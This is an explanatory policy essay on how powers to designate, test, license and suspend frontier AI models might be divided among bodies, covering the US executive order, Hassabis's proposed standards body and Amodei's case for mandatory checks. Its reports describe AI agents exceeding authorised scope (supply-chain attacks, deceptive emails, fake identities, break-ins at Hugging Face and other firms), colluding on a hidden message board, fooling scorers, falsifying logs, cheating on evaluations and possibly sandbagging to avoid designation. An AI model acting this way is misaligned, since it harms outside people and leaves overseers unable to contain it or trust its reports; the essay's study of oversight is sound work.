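# Who should test frontier AI models: one body or several for verification, standards, licensing and emergency powers

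## The powers over a frontier model and who holds them now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs on a user's behalf. Until recently, the few companies that build them decided alone whether a new model was safe enough to release. Governments now want a larger role in that decision because some of the models' abilities are dangerous if misused. In the United States, the turning point was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in the spring of 2026 because it was far faster than people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) links the model directly to the order on government review of frontier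 models that President Trump signed in June.

People who talk about "vetting" a model before release usually treat five separate powers as one. One body can hold all five, or each can belong to a different body.

- Designation is the power to decide which models or developers fall under the rules.
- Standard-setting is the power to decide what testers look for, how they look for it and what result is acceptable.
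- Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a model or developer meets a standard.
- Licensing exists where a developer needs an authority's permission before releasing a model.
- Emergency power is the authority to suspend or restrict a model at once, before the ordinary procedure has run.

A body that can only verify can report that a model is dangerous but can do nothing more about it. The other four powers allow whoever holds them to make decisions.

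Designating a model as "frontier" takes judgment, because the term has no settled definition. Laws and proposals draw the line by training compute, developer size or test scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is within a year of the state of the art. The American order of June 2026 relies on a secret test of hacking ability. A model with excellent general abilities but mediocre hacking skills could therefore meet the paper's definition without meeting the order's.

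### One model from training to release

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron in March and wants to sell access to it in June. The company operates in a country whose legislature has given each of the five powers to a different body.

A regulator first decides whether the rules cover Heron. If the legal threshold is based on computing power, the regulator needs only the developer's records, and the developer could have worked out the answer before training began. If the threshold is based on test scores, someone has to test Heron to find out whether the rules cover it, so designation starts to merge with verification.

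A standards institute set most of the standards before Heron existed. It specified which abilities matter (such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks), which tests measure them, and which scores are too high for a release without safeguards. But if Heron turns out to have a dangerous ability that the institute wrote no test for, the institute has to decide during the review whether to add one, and the company will object, with some reason, that the rules changed after it finished the model.

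Verification runs through April and May. A testing laboratory gets access to Heron, ideally both with its safeguards on, to see what an ordinary customer could do with the model, and with them off, to see what a thief or a skilled attacker could do. The laboratory repeats some of the tests the company has already run and adds others. It might report that Heron completed four of ten simulated network intrusions without safeguards and none with them.

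A licensing authority then reads the report and grants permission, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers. The default rule for missed review deadlines matters a good deal, because an understaffed laboratory lets models through unexamined if a missed deadline counts as approval and delays the whole industry if it counts as refusal.

Two weeks after the June launch, a user publishes a method for removing Heron's safeguards. That afternoon, a minister with emergency power orders the company to suspend access and hears its objections later. The order works only because the company runs Heron on its own computers. If Heron had been an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copies would have stayed in circulation despite the order.

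The company's own staff can use Heron from March onwards, but powers that apply at release do not cover that use, which leaves a gap at the start of this sequence. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that involved an unreleased model.

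### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

The laboratory's work on Heron was an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models but has no regulatory powers, ran a real evaluation in July 2026. It gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacking tasks and internet access, and turned off key safeguards. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub. The result is alarming, but it covers only two models under one set of conditions. It does not show how well either company guards those models or who inside the company can use them.

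Those questions call for an audit, which examines the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. If a developer claimed that only forty employees could copy a model's parameters, an auditor would check by reading access logs and interviewing staff, since testing the model would not help. Brundage and colleagues grade audits in four levels by how much they can establish. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do this.

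Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. For example, a laboratory tests the design of an electric kettle against a published standard and, if it passes, lets the manufacturer display a safety mark. The certificate becomes a licence only when the law forbids selling kettles without it. A government could therefore license frontier models without testing any itself, by requiring a certificate from a private body.

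An accrediting body confirms that the laboratories and auditors who test models are competent and independent. California adopted laws in the autumn of 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, plus an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's standing. An accrediting body can shape the outcome without testing any models itself, because it decides whose findings count.

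### Who holds the powers in the United States

If Heron's developer were American and finished training in December 2026, it would hold most of the five powers over its own model. The large companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add when a model shows them. Under such a framework, the company writes the standard, runs the tests and gives itself permission to release the model. It can also hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, sees that decision as a warning, because the public can't rely much on a safety regime that depends on who the chief executive is. State laws impose some duties on developers. Crowell & Moring list transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits.

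The federal government's main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that began as the AI Safety Institute before the Trump administration reorganised it. CAISI tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers, largely for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Those three companies share early versions of their models before public release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI can neither block a release nor compel a developer to take part, though bills in Congress would enlarge its role.

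Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence, partly because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That phrase is weak evidence about the tests, which she accepts may be rigorous. The voluntary agreements are a better reason for doubt, because a tester that needs a company's goodwill to see its next model has an incentive to avoid antagonizing the company over the current one.

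Outside evaluators test frontier models at the developer's invitation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what these models can do, gets access to OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and publishes its findings. It also receives computing credits from companies it works with. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR, write that developers generally grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An evaluation done on these terms can be accurate but limited to the questions the developer agreed to.

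### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Of these powers, the federal government has most plainly claimed designation. It did so in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In section 3, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, mostly from the White House and the security agencies. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role in building the process but no named role in the determinations.

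The same section provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. Under the order, the government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*, so a developer that offered one week would still be within the terms. Press accounts often describe this as a review in the 30 days before public release, but the period ends when the first outside organisations get the model, which may be well before the public does.

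The order attaches no consequence to what the reviewers find. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That wording limits what officials can base on the order, but Congress could still create a licence by statute. The order also contains no emergency power, although the government restricted particular models in the same month.

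David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the final text because it allows 30 calendar days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. He argued that companies could fit the shorter review in alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. Federal News Network also quotes him as saying that the framework is for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for minor new versions. The order contains no such limit, so whether minor versions are exempt in practice depends on where the NSA sets its threshold, which the order allows it to keep classified.

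The framework itself is also secret. An official confirmed in early August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House presented it to leading AI companies on 4 August. The administration had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know about it only from reports and unnamed sources. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It appears to exclude open-weight models. A group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, runs the review, and the company's own employees would have only limited access to the model during it. That limit would narrow the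 gap around internal use, at least for a few weeks.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". He is wrong in law, because a developer can decline. While the rules are secret, it is harder to judge whether a large company would feel free to do so.

### The Accord, the task force and the new Congress

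On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The accord provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so the companies still set the standards and each chooses its own verifier. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

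Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending around 12 February 2027, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. By then it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The task force is building a system for companies to report incidents, but its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. When Trump announced the task force, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told reporters that nobody yet knew whether Clayton's role would include safety standards or reviews of the most advanced models, MeriTalk reported.

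Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. The Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a law that took any of the five powers away from the companies would need either Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes.

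## The case for public verification before release

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the fullest argument for mandatory checks on new models, which would apply to his own company. Amodei proposes that the United States treat frontier models roughly as it treats aircraft. In his view, both are essential to a modern economy and can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold and the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of any that fall short.

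In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought the risks were too poorly understood for binding rules, so Anthropic backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He changed his mind because of Mythos. Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which gives the details.

Amodei doesn't number his steps, but the case that he and others make for a public check comes down to five claims:

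1. Some of the harms would be severe and would fall on outsiders.
2. Developers have reasons to judge their own models leniently.
3. Outsiders can find what developers miss or do not report.
4. A check before release prevents harm that later remedies cannot undo.
5. A public body has authority, access to secrets and legitimacy that private testers lack.

Someone who accepts every claim except the last still wants verification, but done by private firms. Amodei would accept verification by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

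### Severe harm to people who never used the model

Anthropic's framework covers only four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A buyer who gets a bad product can return it, sue or go elsewhere. Patients whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack have no contract with the developer and may never learn which model the attacker used.

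The evidence is strongest for hacking. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. The builders planted no weaknesses. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take control of the Windows computers in the research division. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

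However, the conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security team was watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router put the models further inside the network than planned. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Amodei says only that the risks from biological weapons may soon follow. Even Sexton (2026), who calls for mandatory vetting in the think tank Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, concedes that the catastrophic impacts are still theoretical.

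That concession matters less than it seems to, because capabilities can change so much from one model to the next. OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it in a single generation. A government that waits for a catastrophe before it acts may get very little warning. Smaller harms have already reached outsiders. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that in late November an AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions shut millions of benefit claimants out of online services for days, though the government had not said who was behind it.

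### The developer's own verdict

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, opposes government preapproval of models, but he describes the financial pressure on developers better than most of its supporters do. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he wrote in June 2026 when he described OpenAI as his future employer, explains that a developer spends an enormous sum on training and earns much of it back in the few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball uses this to show that delay is expensive. But the people who decide whether a worrying test result justifies a delay work for the company that would lose money from it.

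Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about recent break-ins by AI models only because the companies chose to disclose them. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, through a test environment that a contractor had put online by mistake. The models took data in one break-in and planted malware in another. Nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time. The argument fits the Anthropic cases but is too strong for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it before OpenAI confirmed its part. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verifiers, and Ball is also affiliated with it.

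The same events could count in the developers' favour. Anthropic searched for its own failures and published them, and it had already held Mythos back at some cost to itself. A company that hopes to sell models for many years has reason to be careful. But nobody can tell from these disclosures how many incidents went unreported, or how many a company never searched for. Even honest developers can judge their own models leniently, because many test results are ambiguous and a team with a launch date will be tempted to blame a strange one on a faulty test.

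### What outside testers have found

OpenAI and UK AISI both examined GPT-6 Astra before its release and formed different impressions of it. In the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

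UK AISI ran a narrower test of whether models given a hacking exercise in a simulated environment, with the developer's cyber safeguards off, would attack targets outside the exercise. After receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, Astra proposed attacking software outside the task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The testers counted completed supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people trust and install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. To get its code accepted, it invented identities and disputed accurate security reviews from fake accounts. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use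 its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets.

Both findings can be true, because a model can behave better on average in ordinary work and worse in a rare situation that resembles a past incident. This is a good reason to have two testers who ask different questions. UK AISI says the main weakness of its result is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

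The American tester, CAISI, had a similar success with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI with finding two previously unknown vulnerabilities in it. CAISI first thought they were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product but ran these attacks on the version already on sale, so the episode is stronger evidence for outside testing than for testing before release.

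OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices, using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating on a message board they had built, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received hacking exercises that, by mistake, were impossible to solve, and they cooperated to fool the automated scorer.

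Early accounts, including Freedman and Hadfield's, said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so better protection for the answers would not have removed the main reason for the break-in. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had also falsified steps on a small scale, which makes logs less reliable for auditing AI systems.

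The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout. METR took no payment beyond its usual computing credits, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. According to Redwood Research (2026), OpenAI has said elsewhere that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the agreed scope of the investigation covered neither. Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

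Critics of mandatory testing can also point to flaws in the tests. AISI reported on its blog in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Another problem was that Zero Energy, a test AISI expected to use for months, failed to separate strong models from stronger ones on its first run. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Amodei says that when Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of requirements under its voluntary safety policy, the ones that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. These are strong reasons not to write particular tests into a statute, but weaker reasons to rule out outside testing altogether, since AISI was itself an outside tester when it exposed the cheating.

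### Harm before release

The incidents of summer 2026 raise a harder problem for a check just before release. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened during evaluations, so a rule that stopped unsafe models from going on sale would have prevented none of them.

A public tester has had the same kind of accident. In its July evaluation, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and models sent deceptive emails to real people. AISI (2026) disclosed that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But it had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the safeguards to measure their full ability. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising"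 given those two choices. UK AISI admitted that its design had partly enabled the behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

These cases are part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside a test environment, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). A law that requires more testing by more organisations could therefore cause more such accidents, unless someone first checks that each tester can contain the model.

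Supporters of verification can answer that part of the check should happen earlier. A verifier could inspect the test environment before the dangerous evaluations begin and examine how a company uses its models internally. Anthropic's framework would partly do this by having developers publish a risk report every six months. The report would also cover any internal models substantially riskier than the ones they sell, and an outside evaluator would review it. But the Hugging Face attack grew from a first message to its peak in about three days, so a six-monthly review could at best have spotted the weak isolation in advance.

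A check at release would still be useful, because release gives far more people access to a model, including some who want to misuse it. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. Release is easier to reverse when the model runs only on the developer's computers, and the case for checking it beforehand then depends on how much damage users could do before anyone stopped them.

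### The cost of delay

Ball accepts that the catastrophic risks are real, but he objects to making each model wait for government permission. In June he complained about something close to that. The administration had suspended public access to Anthropic's Fable model and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, and he wrote that nobody knew what a developer had to do to satisfy the administration.

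Part of Ball's argument is financial. Every week of delay shortens the brief period in which a developer can recover its costs. Companies are also building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. If the government limits each new model to a hundred or so customers, that investment may not pay off, which would also affect the energy and heavy industries that supply it. Ball doesn't quantify these losses. Suppose the profitable period lasts six months. A 30-day review that began only when everything else was ready would use up a sixth of it, while one that ran alongside the company's own preparations, as Sacks argued it could, might use up none. Competitors facing the same review would lose the same time, although foreign developers might not. The financial objection is strong against an indefinite hold with no published standard, but much weaker against a short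 review with a deadline.

Ball's argument about learning is better. He says nobody can work out in advance what good safeguards look like, just as nobody could have designed the cybersecurity industry when software was new. Developers improve their safeguards by watching large numbers of people use and abuse their models. A long review keeps developers from getting the evidence that would make a model safer. It also keeps the model from defenders who could use it to repair software, and leaves it with a small group of already powerful organisations.

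Sexton proposes tiered release, in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model first. They could use it for defense sooner, and their use would produce some real experience. It would produce less of the experience Ball wants, because a power company's security team will not try the tricks that a million anonymous users will. The early group would also be the kind of narrow circle that worries Ball, though only for some weeks.

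Ball would rather have licensed auditors examine the company. He points out that developers produce many models, and that in future a model may change every week or differ from one user to the next, so permission for a fixed version could soon mean little. Anthropic's framework is closer to this than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests, because it does not make a developer wait for approval of each new model. The developer publishes test results at release, an evaluator regularly reviews its risks, and a government agency can act if the developer breaks the rules or if an assessment finds that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. However, a dangerous model could still be released between two evaluations, which a check before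 release is meant to prevent.

### What a failed test shows

How much delay a test can justify depends on how often it is wrong. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 16 | 98 | 114 |
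| Pass the test | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 models that fail, 16 are dangerous, or about 14%. The rest are false alarms. The test is fairly accurate, but safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the failures. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of dangerous models. If 20% of models were dangerous, two thirds of those that fail would be. For hacking ability in the newest models, the true share may be closer to 20%.

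A 14% chance that a model that fails the test is dangerous can still justify a hold. Holding every model that fails would delay about six safe models for each dangerous one caught, which is worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than six times as much damage as an unnecessary hold. A two-week delay to a commercial product easily meets that condition when the alternative is releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A permanent ban would do far more harm to the developers of safe models and their customers, on the same evidence. A failed test should therefore lead to a short hold and a closer look, and perhaps to tighter safeguards or a restricted release, but not by itself to a ban.

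Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposes such a sequence, with a fast automated screen that errs on the side of raising alarms, then a thorough second test, probably led by human experts, for any model the screen flags. In the invented example, if the 114 failures took a second test with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes, about 23 would fail again and 13 of those would be dangerous, which raises the dangerous share from 14% to 57%. The second test would also wrongly clear about three dangerous models that the first had caught, so the first screen should miss as little as possible. The gain shrinks if both tests make the same mistakes, which could happen if a model recognises simulations and fools both.

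### Why the verifier should be public

Private researchers at METR and Redwood did much of the work described above, so skill alone doesn't justify a government verifier. One other reason to have one is that some tests of hacking or weapons knowledge use classified information, and Anthropic argued in 2024 that only certain governments can run them effectively. Sexton makes the same point and adds that getting this information would be more cumbersome for private auditors. Ball agrees that the security agencies should keep testing models for the threats they understand best, but he thinks they are badly suited to regulating the companies.

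Legal authority matters at least as much. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, but at present a developer can refuse. An agency with legal powers could require that access and would have less reason to worry about losing it in future. UK AISI has found a great deal without such powers, so good testing doesn't always require them, but they are essential when a developer doesn't want to cooperate. A law could also require developers to admit private testers, though the government would still have to enforce it.

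Ball replies that a government body would struggle to do this work well, because good evaluators can earn far more than a government salary and need large amounts of computing power quickly, which public procurement rarely delivers. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton wants Congress to raise to at least $100 million a year. METR's brief investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in free credits, equal to nearly 3% of CAISI's budget. Ball also expects foreign governments to trust a private body more readily than a US government agency. More money would solve some of these problems. Anthropic proposes starting with independent evaluators while the government builds its own ability to test models, which could eventually supplement or replace them.

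Legitimacy is currently the weakest part of the case in the United States. Voters can remove the officials behind a government verifier, but they have no such power over a private laboratory. However, Sexton thinks the action against Fable damaged trust in official decisions because it followed another company's complaint about a way around the model's safeguards, not a systematic evaluation. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism for this reason, and Anthropic's framework includes an option under which the agency could act only on specified violations, not on its own assessment of risk. That would restrain a vindictive administration, but it would also stop the agency from acting on a grave danger that government scientists found in a classified test, unless those scientists were also the developer's official evaluator.

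## How writing the tests can define the frontier

Amodei would use computing power to decide which models need a check. The best-known rival plan, set out in Demis Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, leaves that decision to the organisation that writes the tests. Hassabis published the essay on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that within a week Microsoft's chief executive had endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called it thoughtful. According to Bloomberg, the White House was by then reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

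### What Hassabis proposes

Hassabis wants a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. He expects most of its funding to come from the AI industry, because the body would need highly paid specialists and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and set thresholds on them. Any model that reached the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would also write separate assessments for those models, covering hacking, biological threats and other dangers. It would run those related to national security with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories.

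At first, Frontier Labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved "effective and robust", a Frontier-class model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the assessments had met that standard. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but asked for a precise roadmap to a mandatory one. If the danger grew, Hassabis's scheme could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

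One organisation would therefore designate models, set the standard, carry out at least some of the verification and eventually control the licence. The slowdown is harder to classify as an emergency power, because it would affect unfinished models, whereas an emergency power typically applies to a model already in use. "Coordinating" may also only mean brokering a voluntary agreement.

Hassabis proposes several safeguards. The federal government would oversee the body, whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The independent members would form a majority, according to Axios, which interviewed him for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. In time the body would write its own held-out tests, which developers could not see and so could not train their models to pass. Models below the frontier,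 "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

The exemption offers less protection than it appears to, because the body decides where the frontier begins. A university's model is exempt only while it scores below thresholds that the body can move. Hassabis promises held-out tests for the assessments but not for the benchmarks that decide who is covered. He says only that the body would update those benchmarks regularly. The independent majority is the most useful safeguard because it would apply to every decision the body makes, including where to set the thresholds.

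### From a test score to market access

A testing body's power over the market begins with its choice of what to measure. The American order's hacking test, for example, would miss a model that could help design a pathogen but hacked poorly. Hassabis's longer list includes "best practices" such as watermarking AI-generated images and producing reasoning that people can read. Both may be good ideas, but they are design choices, and a company might fail because people can't read its model's reasoning, even if the model was no more dangerous than a rival's. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry instead that the tests will cover too little. They expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

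Then the body sets a pass mark. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials at the NSA and the government's standards institute, write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment and that test results carry uncertainty nobody reports. No experiment can show that a pass mark of 70 is right and 65 is wrong. The choice depends on how much risk people will accept to avoid a given delay, but people can easily mistake the pass mark for a measurement because it is a number on a technical scale.

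The body would also revise its assessments, perhaps every quarter at first, since a test can stop separating strong models from stronger ones almost at once, as Zero Energy did. But a company that spends six months building a model could see the standard change twice before release, so it would benefit greatly from knowing what the next revision will contain. The Frontier Labs would know, because Hassabis would have the body consult them when it develops the assessments. They understand the models best, and a new organisation could hardly do without them. However, no company is a Frontier Lab until the first thresholds exist, so someone would have to pick the first companies by reputation. Those companies would then help write the assessments that every later entrant has to pass.

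Developers respond to whatever the tests reward. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) describes how test questions leak into training data and how companies tune models to do well on popular leaderboards. Meta drew criticism for submitting a specially optimised version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The version Meta released to the public reportedly did worse. Keeping test questions secret would not have prevented this, because LMArena's visitors write their own questions and Meta could still tune the model to the kind of answer voters like. A verifier would also have had to check that the model it tested was the one the public got.

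When a high score brings a model under the rules, developers can have an incentive to score low. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail tasks like those in the benchmark, while a determined customer might still be able to get the model to do them. Hassabis expects companies to want the Frontier-class designation, which he told Axios would be a "prestige kind of asset". He may be right while the scheme is voluntary and the label brings few burdens. Once Frontier-class models need permission, a company has to weigh the prestige against the delay.

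Established companies might want the threshold set either low or high. A low threshold would burden their smaller rivals, who can least afford it. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a blog post critical of the plan, notes that OpenAI expanded its global affairs team from three people to 35 in 18 months, whereas the French developer Mistral had about 20 employees when its co-founder Cédric O, who was lobbying against heavy European rules, warned that they could kill it. A high threshold would spare the big companies' own cheaper models and keep the "frontier" label exclusive. Either way, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, expects incumbents to have an interest in where the boundary lies, even though he supports the idea and proposed a FINRA for AI three months before Hassabis did.

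### Five models and three benchmarks

Suppose the body scores models from 0 to 100 on hacking, biology and office work, and combines the results into one number. The model names and scores here are invented. Alder and Birch are the flagship models of two large companies. Cedar is a cheaper model from Birch's developer, Dogwood comes from a start-up that makes security software, and Elm is an open-weight model from a smaller competitor. The last three columns show the combined score with all three benchmarks weighted equally, with hacking weighted at 60%, and with biology weighted at 60%. In the last two cases, the other benchmarks count for 20% each.

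| Model | Hacking | Biology | Office work | Equal weights | Hacking 60% | Biology 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 84 | 76 |
| Birch | 50 | 85 | 90 | 75 | 65 | 79 |
| Cedar | 50 | 65 | 80 | 65 | 59 | 65 |
| Dogwood | 95 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 71 | 45 |
| Elm | 60 | 75 | 60 | 65 | 63 | 69 |

With equal weights and a threshold of 70, Alder and Birch need permission. Dogwood, the best hacker of the five, does not, because its weak biology and office work pull its average down. If the body gives hacking 60% of the weight and keeps the same threshold, Dogwood needs permission and Birch no longer does, although neither model has changed. If the body instead keeps equal weights and lowers the threshold to 60, Cedar and Elm join Alder and Birch, so every model except Dogwood needs permission.

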